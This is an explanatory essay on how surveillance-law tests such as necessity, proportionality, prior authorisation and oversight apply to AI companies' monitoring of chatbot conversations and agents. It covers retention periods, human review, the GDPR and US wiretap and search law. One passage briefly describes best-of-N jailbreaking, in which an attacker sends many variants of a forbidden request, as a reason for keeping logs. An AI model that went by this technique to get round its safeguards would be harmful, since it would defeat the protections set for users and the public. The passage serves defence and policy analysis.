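# Applying surveillance-law tests to the monitoring of AI conversations and agents: necessity, proportionality, judicial authorisation and transparency

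## The tests that surveillance law applies

AI monitoring is the inspection, by software or people, of what users type to a chatbot, what it answers, and what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) do on a user's behalf. The companies that run these systems monitor them to catch misuse. They store records of conversations and sometimes pass one to the police. For half a century, courts have ruled on a similar practice, the state's interception of letters, phone calls and email. They ask whether published law allows the interception, whether the state needs it, whether the gain outweighs the intrusion, and whether anyone independent approves it and checks it afterwards.

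Much of this law comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may intrude on them only if the intrusion is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of a fixed list of purposes. The list includes national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of other people's rights.

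### The tests one at a time

Suppose detectives want to tap the phone of a woman they suspect of importing cocaine. The tap would be an *interference*, the human rights term for any act that intrudes on a protected right and so needs justification. The threshold is low, so recording her calls is an interference even if nobody ever plays them back.

*Legality* means that published rules let people foresee the kinds of situation in which the authorities may monitor them, though the police need not warn a suspect. A statute that names drug trafficking as a ground for tapping phones meets this test, unlike a police manual that no outsider can read. The interference must also have a *legitimate aim*, which means one of the purposes listed in Article 8. Those purposes cover catching a smuggler but not finding out how she votes. States seldom fail this second test. Duroy and Scheinin (2026) remark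 in *National Security as Exception* that, in practice, a government only has to invoke a legitimate aim to satisfy it.

Necessity and proportionality cause more argument, and people often confuse them. *Necessity* requires that the tap serve the aim and that no less intrusive means would serve it as well, so the tap fails if customs officers can get the same evidence by opening the woman's shipping containers. *Proportionality* requires that the benefit of the monitoring outweigh the harm to the people monitored. A tap may be the only way to solve a crime and still fail this test. For example, the theft of a bicycle doesn't justify listening to a family's phone calls for three months. Duroy and Scheinin say the comparison requires estimating both the benefit that the surveillance has brought or can reasonably be expected to bring and the damage to privacy. Before either test, they ask whether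 the measure touches the "essence" of the right, a small core that no benefit can justify invading.

Other tests concern checks on the detectives. *Prior authorisation* is approval by a judge or other independent body before the monitoring starts, as when a judge reads the detectives' application and allows them to tap one number for three months. *Independent oversight* continues during and after the tap. For example, an inspector from outside the police reads the file to check that the listening stopped on time. *Notification* means telling the person afterwards, for instance in a letter saying that the police recorded her calls between March and June. A *remedy* is a way to complain to a body with the power to act, such as a tribunal that can order the police to destroy the recordings.

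### How the Court built them

The European Court of Human Rights laid the foundations for these tests in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). Five German lawyers objected to a statute, the G 10, which let the authorities open mail and listen to phone calls to protect the state. They could not show that anyone had listened to them, and the government told the Court that nobody had. The Court heard their case anyway, because if only people with proof could challenge a secret measure, its secrecy would take away their protection. It also held that the mere existence of such a law interferes with the rights of everyone who uses the post or the telephone, because the threat of surveillance restrains what people say to each other.

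It also accepted that a democracy facing espionage and terrorism may need secret surveillance, though only so far as "strictly necessary for safeguarding the democratic institutions", and only with adequate and effective guarantees against abuse. The G 10 had a good many of those:

- Officials needed factual grounds for suspecting someone of particular serious offences, and had to show that other methods were hopeless or considerably harder.
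- An order lasted three months at most, and an extension required a fresh application.
- An official qualified to be a judge went through the intercepted material first, passed on what was relevant and destroyed the rest.
- A five-member parliamentary board, with the opposition represented, received a report at least every six months, and an independent commission could make the minister stop.

The statute did not provide for a judge to approve or supervise the surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights called judicial control desirable in principle, because surveillance is so easy to abuse and targets who don't know they are being watched cannot defend themselves. But it judged the board and the commission independent enough, and found unanimously that Germany had not breached the Convention. The Court also accepted as sufficient the German rule on notification, which required the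 authorities to inform people once they could do so without endangering the purpose of the surveillance.

By 2006 these guarantees had become a list of six minimum safeguards that a surveillance statute must contain. The European Court of Human Rights set them out in *Weber and Saravia v. Germany*, which concerned a later version of the G 10 that allowed "strategic monitoring", the interception of telecommunications to spot dangers such as an armed attack or international terrorism. The safeguards include a definition of the people whose phones the authorities may tap and a limit on how long they may do it. The Court again found Germany's safeguards acceptable and dismissed the complaint as manifestly ill-founded. On duration, for example, officials could extend a three-month order by three months at a time, as long as the statutory conditions still held.

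Russia fared worse in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), where the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8. Russian law required a court order for a tap, but it also made phone operators install equipment that let the security service listen without showing the operator the order. The court applied the six safeguards to surveillance for national security as well as for criminal investigations, and also examined supervision, notification and remedies. *Zakharov* shows why a surveillance system should not be judged by its formal rules alone, since requiring a judge's approval protects nobody if officials can bypass it undetected.

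### Targeted and bulk surveillance

In *targeted* surveillance, such as a tap on a suspect's phone, the authorities start with a person and collect that person's communications, whereas *bulk* surveillance starts with the traffic. *Bulk Surveillance* (Ní Loideáin, 2021) describes bulk interception as collecting, retaining and examining the private communications of vast numbers of people, perhaps millions. It appeals to intelligence agencies mainly because it may reveal suspects they do not yet know about.

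The leading case followed Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about how British and American agencies collected internet traffic. Companies, charities and individuals challenged the United Kingdom at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. According to a British parliamentary committee, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ drew traffic from a small percentage of the roughly 100,000 channels that connect the global internet and filtered it with "selectors", such as a target's email address. Analysts read very little of what came through.

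In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights declined to hold bulk interception unlawful in itself. It reasoned that terrorists and hackers had become good at evading older methods, and that nobody could predict the route a message would take across the internet. The Court also relied on the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had concluded that no combination of targeted interception, human sources and commercial cyber-defence products could replace bulk interception.

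A statute for targeted surveillance can protect people from the start by naming the offences and the kinds of suspect that justify a tap. Bulk interception does not start with a suspect, and the Court accepted that reasonable suspicion is a poor fit for it. In the Court's view, the intrusion is fairly minor when traffic is first captured, if the system discards the material at once, and grows until an analyst reads a particular person's messages. The Court therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". Someone must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, an independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and independent supervision and later review must follow. The Court turned the six older safeguards into eight criteria, and it expects a state's law to define each of them clearly.

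| | Minimum safeguards for interception (2006) | Criteria for bulk interception (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nature of the offences that justify an order | Grounds for authorising bulk interception |
| 2 | Categories of people liable to interception | Circumstances that may expose an individual's communications to interception |
| 3 | No separate item | Procedure for granting authorisation |
| 4 | Procedure for examining, using and storing the data | Procedures for selecting, examining and using the material |
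| 5 | Precautions when passing data to others | Precautions when passing material to others |
| 6 | Limit on duration; rules on erasure (two items) | Limits on duration and storage; rules on erasure |
| 7 | No separate item | Supervision by an independent authority with power to act on breaches |
| 8 | No separate item | Independent review after the event, with power to act on breaches |

Some details of the criteria are more flexible than campaigners wanted. The authorising body need not be a judge if it is independent of the executive, but it must know the purpose of the interception, the channels affected and at least the categories of selector. Each selector tied to an identifiable person needs its own written justification, which the agency must verify internally before analysts use the selector. Agencies need not notify the people whose communications they intercept if anyone who suspects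 interception can go to an independent body whose decisions bind the agencies. The European Court of Human Rights thought that such a body might protect people better than notification, since a national security exception can leave a duty to notify with no practical effect.

The United Kingdom lost because its strong checks after the fact did not make up for gaps in how it authorised surveillance. Inspectors examined 970 warrants in 2016, equal to 61 percent of those in force at the end of the year, and a specialised tribunal could hear anybody's complaint, quash warrants and order the destruction of records. The Court found both effective. But a government minister issued the warrants, the applications did not identify categories of selector, and nobody had to approve selectors for identifiable people in advance. The government also told the Court that it usually deleted material well before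 the published two-year maximum, but the Court wanted the shorter periods in published rules too, since a practice that outsiders cannot see does little to establish legality.

Duroy and Scheinin think that the Court conceded far too much. On their reading, the eight criteria examine only legality at length, and the judges then take the government's word on necessity and proportionality. They also re-examined six short case studies that the British reviewer had published in 2015 as successes for bulk interception. In at least four of them, and possibly all six, investigators seem to have already had a suspicion and used bulk data to follow it up. If so, the cases are poor evidence that bulk collection finds unknown suspects. Defenders of the Court see its attention to procedure as proper restraint towards national authorities, and the judges had only limited information about these secret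 systems. But the critics have a point about the reasoning, because the Court accepted other people's conclusion that bulk interception was indispensable and did not itself compare the security gained with the privacy lost.

In two Bulgarian cases from 2026, the Court focused on safeguards. In February, in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, it found a violation because a law that let the secret services plant undercover agents in organisations and the liberal professions offered no effective guarantees against arbitrary action (Vassileva, 2026). The demand for safeguards therefore extends well beyond wiretaps. In April, in *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria*, the Court examined five forms of review and supervision over the national security agency's data processing and found none of them effective. It decided the case on legality and did not consider necessity, according to Lexxion's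 *Data Protection Insider, Issue 153* (2026). In other settings, the eight criteria should therefore test procedure well, but necessity and proportionality will have to be assessed separately.

### Principles and laws outside Strasbourg

Civil society groups wrote a stricter code. A coalition of privacy and technology experts drafted the *International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance* (2013), better known as the Necessary and Proportionate principles. There are thirteen:

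1. Legality
2. Legitimate aim
3. Necessity
4. Adequacy, meaning that the surveillance must be suited to its aim
5. Proportionality
6. Competent judicial authority
7. Due process
8. User notification
9. Transparency
10. Public oversight
11. Integrity of communications and systems, which rules out forcing companies to build in surveillance capabilities
12. Safeguards for international cooperation
13. Safeguards against illegitimate access

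More than 600 organisations and 270,000 individuals have endorsed the principles, according to Necessary and Proportionate's *13 Principles*. The principles interpret human rights law that binds states, but they are not themselves binding, and in places they are stricter than the Strasbourg court's requirements. The drafters wanted an independent judge to make the decisions, whereas the Court accepts an independent body. They also treated notification as the normal rule and put the burden of proving necessity on the state. They offered the principles to industry, as well as to governments and campaigners, as a framework for evaluating surveillance laws and practices.

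The United States achieves some of the same aims through warrants and statutes. The Fourth Amendment to its Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, the police generally need a judge's warrant to read private messages, and separate statutes govern wiretaps and foreign intelligence. But American law has no general proportionality test. A judge who finds probable cause for a warrant does not ordinarily weigh the likely benefit of the search against the loss of privacy.

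Judges and campaigners designed all these tests for states monitoring people. Companies do most AI monitoring, and they have contracts with their users but no minister or parliament to answer for them. Some of this monitoring is directed at AI agents, which have no rights under Article 8, although the people whose messages and files they handle do. This raises the questions of how far the tests still work when a company does the monitoring, and what should replace them when it monitors an AI agent.

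## Listing what is monitored, by whom and why

An assessment of AI monitoring should start with an inventory, because the legal tests apply to particular acts. "We monitor chats for safety" could describe software that scores a message and discards it, or a contractor who reads a month of somebody's conversations. A company may easily justify the software but struggle to justify the contractor, so the inventory should list them separately.

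Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, offer a rule for when an inventory of monitoring needs a new line. They use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people share information in a setting with its own norms, and that passing it on in breach of those norms violates privacy. They describe any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the condition under which it moves. A change in any of these makes a new flow, which needs its own justification. The inventory therefore gets a new line whenever somebody new sees the data or the company puts it to a new use. Each line should also record how long the company keeps the data and which published document permits this, since legality depends on published rules.

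### Following one message

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT, "My sister's ex keeps turning up at her house. How do I get rid of him for good?" She probably wants to know about restraining orders, but her message could also be read as a request for help harming him. Three OpenAI documents describe most of what could happen next: *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and a help page on who OpenAI allows to read user content.

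| Stage | Who or what sees the message | Purpose | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | The model, along with the earlier conversation | To answer her | This step needs no lasting copy |
| Storage | Systems of OpenAI and its service providers | To give her a chat history, and to improve models if her settings allow | Until she deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Automated classification | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other software | To find rule-breaking and signs of harm | No period given for the results |
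| Flag | The review system | To choose what people will read | No period given |
| Human review | Trained reviewers | To dismiss the flag, act on the account or escalate | Longer than 30 days after deletion if security or the law requires |
| Deeper investigation | Staff with more expertise | To assess the risk of serious real-world harm | As for human review |
| Account action | Enforcement staff, and reviewers of any appeal | To stop misuse of the service | No period given |
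| Possible disclosure | An outside recipient, such as the police or a court | To prevent harm or obey the law | The recipient's rules apply |

A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, such as threats or fraud. OpenAI also uses hash matching, which compares a fingerprint of an uploaded file with fingerprints of known illegal images. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI said it scanned every image and video uploaded to its consumer services for child sexual abuse material. It is less clear how much text OpenAI scans. In August 2025 a reporter asked OpenAI whether it scans every chat, but the company had not answered when heise online published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. The 2026 statement describes detection "at scale" but does not give the share of chats covered. A careful assessor would assume that OpenAI scans every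 chat until it says otherwise.

When the software flags a conversation as possibly dangerous or against the rules, it creates new information about the woman, which may be wrong and can lead to much closer scrutiny. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time as well as the flagged words. In this example the context would help her, because a question about restraining orders two messages earlier makes the innocent reading much more likely. But in reading that context, the reviewer may also learn about her sister's divorce and her own insomnia, which the software did not flag.

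The reviewer's decision largely determines what happens next. Low-risk cases end at this review, and OpenAI bans users who have seriously broken its rules. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts and include measures to detect new ones, so it involves more data than the original chat. Users can appeal. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the overall risk against structured criteria. It does this only for "a limited subset of cases". It may then notify the police. The thresholds for doing so need separate assessment.

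Some disclosures reveal only part of a conversation. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the chats, but OpenAI may alert them when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The inventory should therefore record each recipient and what they receive.

### How long companies keep chats, and who reads them

Storage periods depend on the company, the product and whether the chat has been flagged. For personal accounts, the main sources besides OpenAI's are Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (for its chatbot Claude), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and Microsoft's privacy FAQ for people still using the pre-August 2026 version of its Copilot chatbot.

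| Provider | Ordinary personal chats | Flagged or human-reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer where security or the law requires |
| Anthropic | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 2 years if flagged; classification scores up to 7 years |
| Google | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit; temporary chats 72 hours | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them |
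| Microsoft (older app) | 18 months by default | No separate period given |

An inventory should list exceptions to the ordinary retention period as well as the period itself. If one of Google's reviewers reads a chat in December 2026 and the user deletes it the next day, Google may still hold a copy in December 2029. If Anthropic's software flags a Claude conversation in December 2026, the company may keep the text until December 2028 and the score until December 2033. For five years, Anthropic could hold a score suggesting that someone broke its rules but no longer have the text needed to check it.

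Courts can also order companies to suspend the deletion of data. When a court did so in OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times, OpenAI had to explain to its users how the order affected their data.

More people may be able to read a chat than many users would guess. OpenAI lets authorised staff and service providers read chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It logs all such access. Google uses both its own reviewers and contractors, and disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors receive them. Turning off the "Keep Activity" setting stops future chats from going to people who improve the product, but Google may still have people read them to protect itself, its users and the public.

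Microsoft offers no opt-out from human review in the older Copilot. It also works with outside research organisations, which may study conversation logs to learn things such as how people search for extremist content. An inventory that lists only employees would miss these researchers. Microsoft does not use prompts, responses or file contents from the app released on 18 August 2026 to train foundation models, the large general models that products like Copilot run on. An inventory should therefore name the version of each product.

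Meta is less specific. Its AI terms, as Cheon and colleagues quote them, allow review that "may be automated or manual (human)". Meta decides case by case how long to store what it calls Related Service Data from the Meta AI app, a category that includes pre-processed data. An assessor would have to ask whether the category includes the chats themselves.

### What changes for business customers

Many businesses use a model through an API, which lets their software send it text and receive answers. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of this traffic for up to 30 days, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Approved customers can get *zero data retention*, under which OpenAI does not keep prompts and responses after processing them.

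Even when a customer has no-retention terms, software checks each exchange as it passes through, and if it detects possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. OpenAI also reserves the right to exclude particular models from those terms if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must warn the customer in writing, and its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

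No-retention terms make some attacks harder to detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A single variation may look harmless. In June 2026 Anthropic therefore began to require 30-day retention for its most capable models, even from many customers that previously had no-retention terms. Its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them when, for example, a conversation is flagged, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

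Banks, hospitals and law firms disliked the requirement, and both companies have since designed ways to look for patterns without reading customers' text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software compares related exchanges and reports only the category and severity of an alert to OpenAI. Anthropic announced a similar system in September 2026, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage, and flags go to the customer's staff. Nobody at Anthropic is required to read them.

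These designs reduce what the provider sees, but someone may still read the chats. If a bank's security team reviews flagged chats, an employee who asked Claude about a grievance against her manager may prefer that a stranger at Anthropic read hers rather than a colleague. The inventory therefore needs a separate line for the *deployer*, the organisation that gives people the AI system to use.

Google also largely lets deployers decide how long to store conversations. In the business version of the Gemini app, administrators can keep them for up to 36 months. Without permission, Google does not have people review these conversations or use them to train models for others. According to an older page on Copilot for Microsoft 365, abuse monitoring happens in real time and Microsoft has no standing access to customer data.

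Even a single provider's pages can give different retention periods. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that conversation content is not retained by default, except for its most capable models, while Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that API users' data is generally deleted within 30 days. The first page adds that Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under a no-retention arrangement. A customer should settle such points in its contract and record the longer period until then.

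### The comparison with bulk interception

In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into four stages. An agency first collects and holds communications, software selects some of them, analysts examine the selection, and the agency then keeps, uses or shares the results. Article 8 applies at every stage, and the need for safeguards grows as the intrusion increases.

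AI monitoring follows a similar course. It starts with everybody's traffic rather than a particular suspect's, software narrows it down, and people read a small part of what remains. The parallel is closest at human review, where a company's reviewer, like an intelligence analyst, reads the words of a particular person whom software has picked out. This suggests putting the strictest controls on human review and whatever follows it.

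The comparison between GCHQ and OpenAI is weakest at collection. GCHQ copied messages that would have reached their recipients without its help, whereas OpenAI is one party to the conversation and has to process the woman's text to answer her. Treating that processing as surveillance would make every chatbot reply an interference. Cheon and colleagues treat using a conversation to produce a response as the baseline, and ask for a justification of anything further. They acknowledge that this is a normative choice, not one derived from what users expect. The baseline is sensible because it separates what the user asked for from what the company added.

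A saved chat gives a user a history to return to, but the same copy can also serve an investigation. Temporary chats make the second use easier to see, because they stay out of the user's history while OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The Court was lenient about initial interception on the assumption that the agency discards material at once, so a company that stores every chat for a month cannot rely on that leniency. A company whose software checks each message and immediately deletes it has a better claim to it.

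Selection also works differently. A selector such as an email address picks out messages to or from a particular account, while a classifier has to assess the meaning of messages from people nobody suspects. The four stages have no obvious place for a ban. A company can use what it learns to cut someone off from the service without involving any authority, so account action needs its own line in the list even when the company shares no information with outsiders.

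### Splitting up "safety"

The most common mistake in stating purposes is to group fraud, self-harm, weapons and product improvement under the single heading "safety". That purpose is too broad for anyone to judge whether reading a chat is necessary, or when the company will no longer need the chat. Google, for example, lists fraud, abuse and security together with technical issues such as bugs, although someone fixing a bug rarely needs the same data as someone tracing a fraud ring.

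Two uses belong on separate lines if they call for different data, readers, storage periods or consequences. A company might split "safety" like this:

| Purpose | Data it needs | Who reads it | When the need ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping fraud | Payment details, log-in patterns, similar messages across accounts | Fraud investigators | When the case and any appeal close |
| Helping someone at risk of self-harm | Mainly the current conversation | Usually nobody, as the model can show crisis contacts itself | When the conversation ends, unless a person has to step in |
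| Preventing weapons development | Related requests over days or weeks | Specialists in the weapon concerned | After a fixed period for finding patterns |
| Improving the product | A sample without names or account details | Trained raters, if the user agrees | When the company retires the dataset |

The split also shows where data collected for one purpose is used for another. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's privacy policy that applies even to users who have opted out of model training. If Anthropic flags their conversations for safety review, it may still use them for model improvement, to get better at detecting harmful content, enforce its policies or advance safety research. The aim is reasonable, since detection software needs examples. But a *false positive*, a harmless conversation wrongly marked as dangerous, would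 then override the user's choice. The list should put reviewing a conversation and training on it on separate lines, so that a reviewer who clears the conversation can also remove it from the training data.

Advertising needs its own entry in the list of monitoring purposes. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, describes a policy change that brought prompts and responses from Meta's AI features under Facebook's general privacy policy. A user might accept Meta scanning a question about debt for signs of fraud but still object to Meta using the same question to choose a loan advertisement.

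## Deciding whether the tests bind a private company

Because surveillance law mostly restrains governments, a user cannot take OpenAI to the Strasbourg court under Article 8, or sue it for an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The tests can still apply to a company in other ways. In Europe, data protection law applies much the same tests directly to companies. In the United States, a company is largely free to inspect its own service until the government gets involved.

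### The European state's duty to protect

Article 8 obliges states to protect people from each other as well as from officials. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), a man had sexually assaulted a sixteen-year-old girl with a mental disability, and a gap in Dutch law prevented anyone from prosecuting him. The European Court of Human Rights found against the Netherlands, although no official had harmed her. The Court has since applied the same duty to a case in which a private employer read an employee's messages. A state that let AI companies read any chat for any reason might therefore breach Article 8 itself.

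This route is slow and gives a user little power over the company. She must first exhaust the national courts, and her case in Strasbourg is then against the state, which has considerable freedom in how it protects her. The state's duty to protect people can also be a reason for more monitoring. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), somebody had posted a dating advert in the name of a twelve-year-old boy, and Finnish confidentiality rules gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the poster. The Court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy. A government could cite that ruling to support requiring chatbot companies to identify dangerous users.

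### Legitimate interests under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies directly, including American ones that offer services to people in the EU. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases, and the natural one for safety scanning is *legitimate interests*. The EU's Court of Justice applies it in three steps: the company or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the company must need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

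Suppose a company scans every chat to catch people who use its chatbot to write phishing emails. Its purpose qualifies as a legitimate interest because the GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention as one. But the scan fails on necessity if payment details and log-in patterns would expose the same fraudsters. In the balancing step, the company must weigh what users reasonably expect, how private the material is, what happens to someone the software wrongly flags, and whether children use the service. Users can also object to the processing, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

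The answer changes as the company does more with the data:

| What the company does | Purpose | Necessity | Balance and likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scores a chat for phishing and discards the score | Protecting the service | Sound if account data alone misses the fraud | Small intrusion; probably lawful |
| An employee reads a flagged chat and its context | Checking the flag | Sound if software cannot settle the matter | Serious intrusion; defensible with access limits and an appeal |
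| The company keeps the score for seven years | Recognising repeat offenders | Hard to show for a low or disputed score | Doubtful if the text has gone and the user cannot contest the score |
| The company searches chats mainly to find suspects for the police | Detecting crime for the state | Not reached | Fails on purpose |

The last row follows from *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), in which the Court of Justice considered Meta's reasons for combining its users' data. The Court held that a private operator cannot in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with the police to prevent or prosecute crime, because that aim is unrelated to its commercial activity. The operator needs a legal obligation to do so. The Court also held that a social network cannot justify processing in advance and in the abstract by saying that it protects someone's life. A specific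 threat to a particular person may still justify disclosure.

That ruling gives a company good reason to keep its own purposes, such as excluding bomb-makers from its chatbot, separate from the state's, such as helping the police find them. A single scan can serve both purposes, and the Court did not say how to treat one that does. A careful company would design the scan to enforce its own rules and justify each disclosure to the police separately.

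### Sensitive data

The GDPR is much stricter about data that reveal health, sex life, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or trade union membership. Article 9 prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. A company would need, for example, the user's explicit consent or a national or EU law that serves a substantial public interest.

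People tell chatbots about these things, often in the middle of a question about something else. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects a batch of data it cannot separate, one sensitive item can bring the whole batch under the prohibition. Read literally, that would make it unlawful to scan almost any long chat history without explicit consent or a special law. *GC and Others v. CNIL* (2019) is a milder precedent for companies. There the Court applied the prohibition to a search engine only within its powers and capabilities, chiefly once someone asked it to remove a link. By analogy, a phishing classifier that passes over a remark about insomnia is not really processing health data.

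This defence is much weaker for a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk, because its purpose is to infer something about the user's mental health. The scanning that many users would most readily accept may therefore have the weakest legal basis. Flagging violence raises a related problem under Article 10, which restricts the use of data about criminal offences and may cover a record that someone appears to be planning one.

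### Whether a chatbot is a communications service

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of communications. It generally forbids anyone except the users from listening to, storing or otherwise monitoring a message without the users' consent, and a company's legitimate interests do not exempt it from this rule. Since 21 December 2020 the directive has covered messaging apps and web-based email as well as phone companies, as the recitals in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) explain.

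Whether it covers a chatbot depends on the definition of an interpersonal communications service. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (Akalin and Giaretta, 2026) quotes the definition as a service that enables "direct interpersonal and interactive exchange of information". A woman asking ChatGPT about her sister's ex is not exchanging information with another person, so her chat probably falls outside the definition. The preamble to the EU's telecoms code could support the opposite view, because it includes communications with a company if a human takes part on at least one side. But it seems a stretch to treat the service itself as the person she is writing to.

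The position changes when a chatbot joins a group chat or an AI agent writes to somebody's landlord. Akalin and Giaretta argue that the definition could already cover robots that connect people, such as the AV1, a small classroom robot that lets a child who cannot come to school take part from home. The definition excludes services in which contact between people is only a minor extra, and a chatbot company would no doubt rely on that exclusion.

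If ordinary chats fall outside the ePrivacy Directive, a message to a sister on a messaging app has stronger protection than the same words typed to a chatbot. Chatbot companies would have only the GDPR to satisfy, as messaging companies did until late 2020.

### Private searches in the United States

The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a search by a private person acting on their own initiative. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents. The Supreme Court held that the employees' search was private and that the agents could repeat it without a warrant, provided they searched no further than the employees had. A chemical test on the powder did not count as a further search, because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

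Courts disagree about how far this *private search doctrine* extends when software scans the files. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email with a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email unopened to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. A federal appeals court held that the Center was acting for the government and had searched further than AOL. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four images, and Google reported them without any employee looking at them. The appeals court for California and other western states held that the police needed a warrant to open the files. Two other appeals courts have allowed the police to look at matched files without a warrant, partly because a match is so reliable.

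A classifier's guess about what a paragraph means is much less reliable than a match with a known image. If a chatbot company sends the police a flagged chat that nobody has read, under *Wilson* the police probably need a warrant to open it. If an employee has read the chat, the police have a better argument that they may read as much as the employee did. So careful human review protects users from mistaken referrals, but it may also increase what the police can see without a judge's approval.

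A search stops being private when the company acts as the government's instrument. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, asks whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the police or to serve its own ends. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo and Facebook had searched the accounts of a man involved in child sex tourism and reported him. He argued that federal law made them agents of the state, because it requires companies to report child abuse material they find. The court disagreed, reasoning that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", since companies remain free not to search (quoted in De Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*).

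The distinction makes sense because a duty to report concerns what a company has already found by its own choice, whereas under a duty to search, the state decides that the company will look through everybody's messages. But a company that isn't legally required to search can still act for the state. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railways to test some workers for drugs and alcohol. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests, claimed a right to the results and made plain that it wanted the tests done. It then found the tests reasonable.

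### Wiretap law and consent

In the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, Congress limited when companies may intercept communications or disclose stored ones. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that a chatbot's prompts and responses are protected contents, even though no second person takes part. She points out that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website's server as electronic communications for more than twenty years. American law may therefore protect chatbot conversations that EU communications law does not cover.

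The exceptions are wide, however. A provider's staff may intercept messages when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property, which fits a scan for fraud much better than a scan for advertising. A separate exception covers emergency disclosures. Federal law also permits interception if one party to the communication consents, and a chatbot company can argue that it is a party. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent. A business that puts another company's chatbot on its website therefore runs a real risk of being sued, and the law firm Pierce Atwood's *Chat with Caution* recommends affirmative consent and a notice inside the chat.

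Most companies rely on their terms of service for consent. American judges have accepted this when the terms were specific. In 2013 and 2014, a federal judge in California ruled on two email services that scanned messages. She found that Yahoo's users had consented, because its terms stated that software scanned and analysed their messages. But she let a case against Google continue, because a warning that it might screen for objectionable content did not tell users that it would read their email to target advertisements. Similarly, a company that discloses scanning "for safety" may not have permission to train a model on the results.

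Even clear terms are weak evidence of what users have knowingly agreed to. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Its terms allowed it to share data with the National Security Agency and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98 percent of the students missed these clauses. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed, so accepting a long contract in order to use a service is not enough. Terms of service help with legality because a diligent reader can foresee the monitoring from them, but they cannot show that it is necessary or proportionate.

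### When a government asks for more monitoring

In February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June over chats about gun violence but had not told the police. In March Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted the company to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the aim was to reassess whether each should go to the national police. Solomon said Altman had told him reassessments were already under way.

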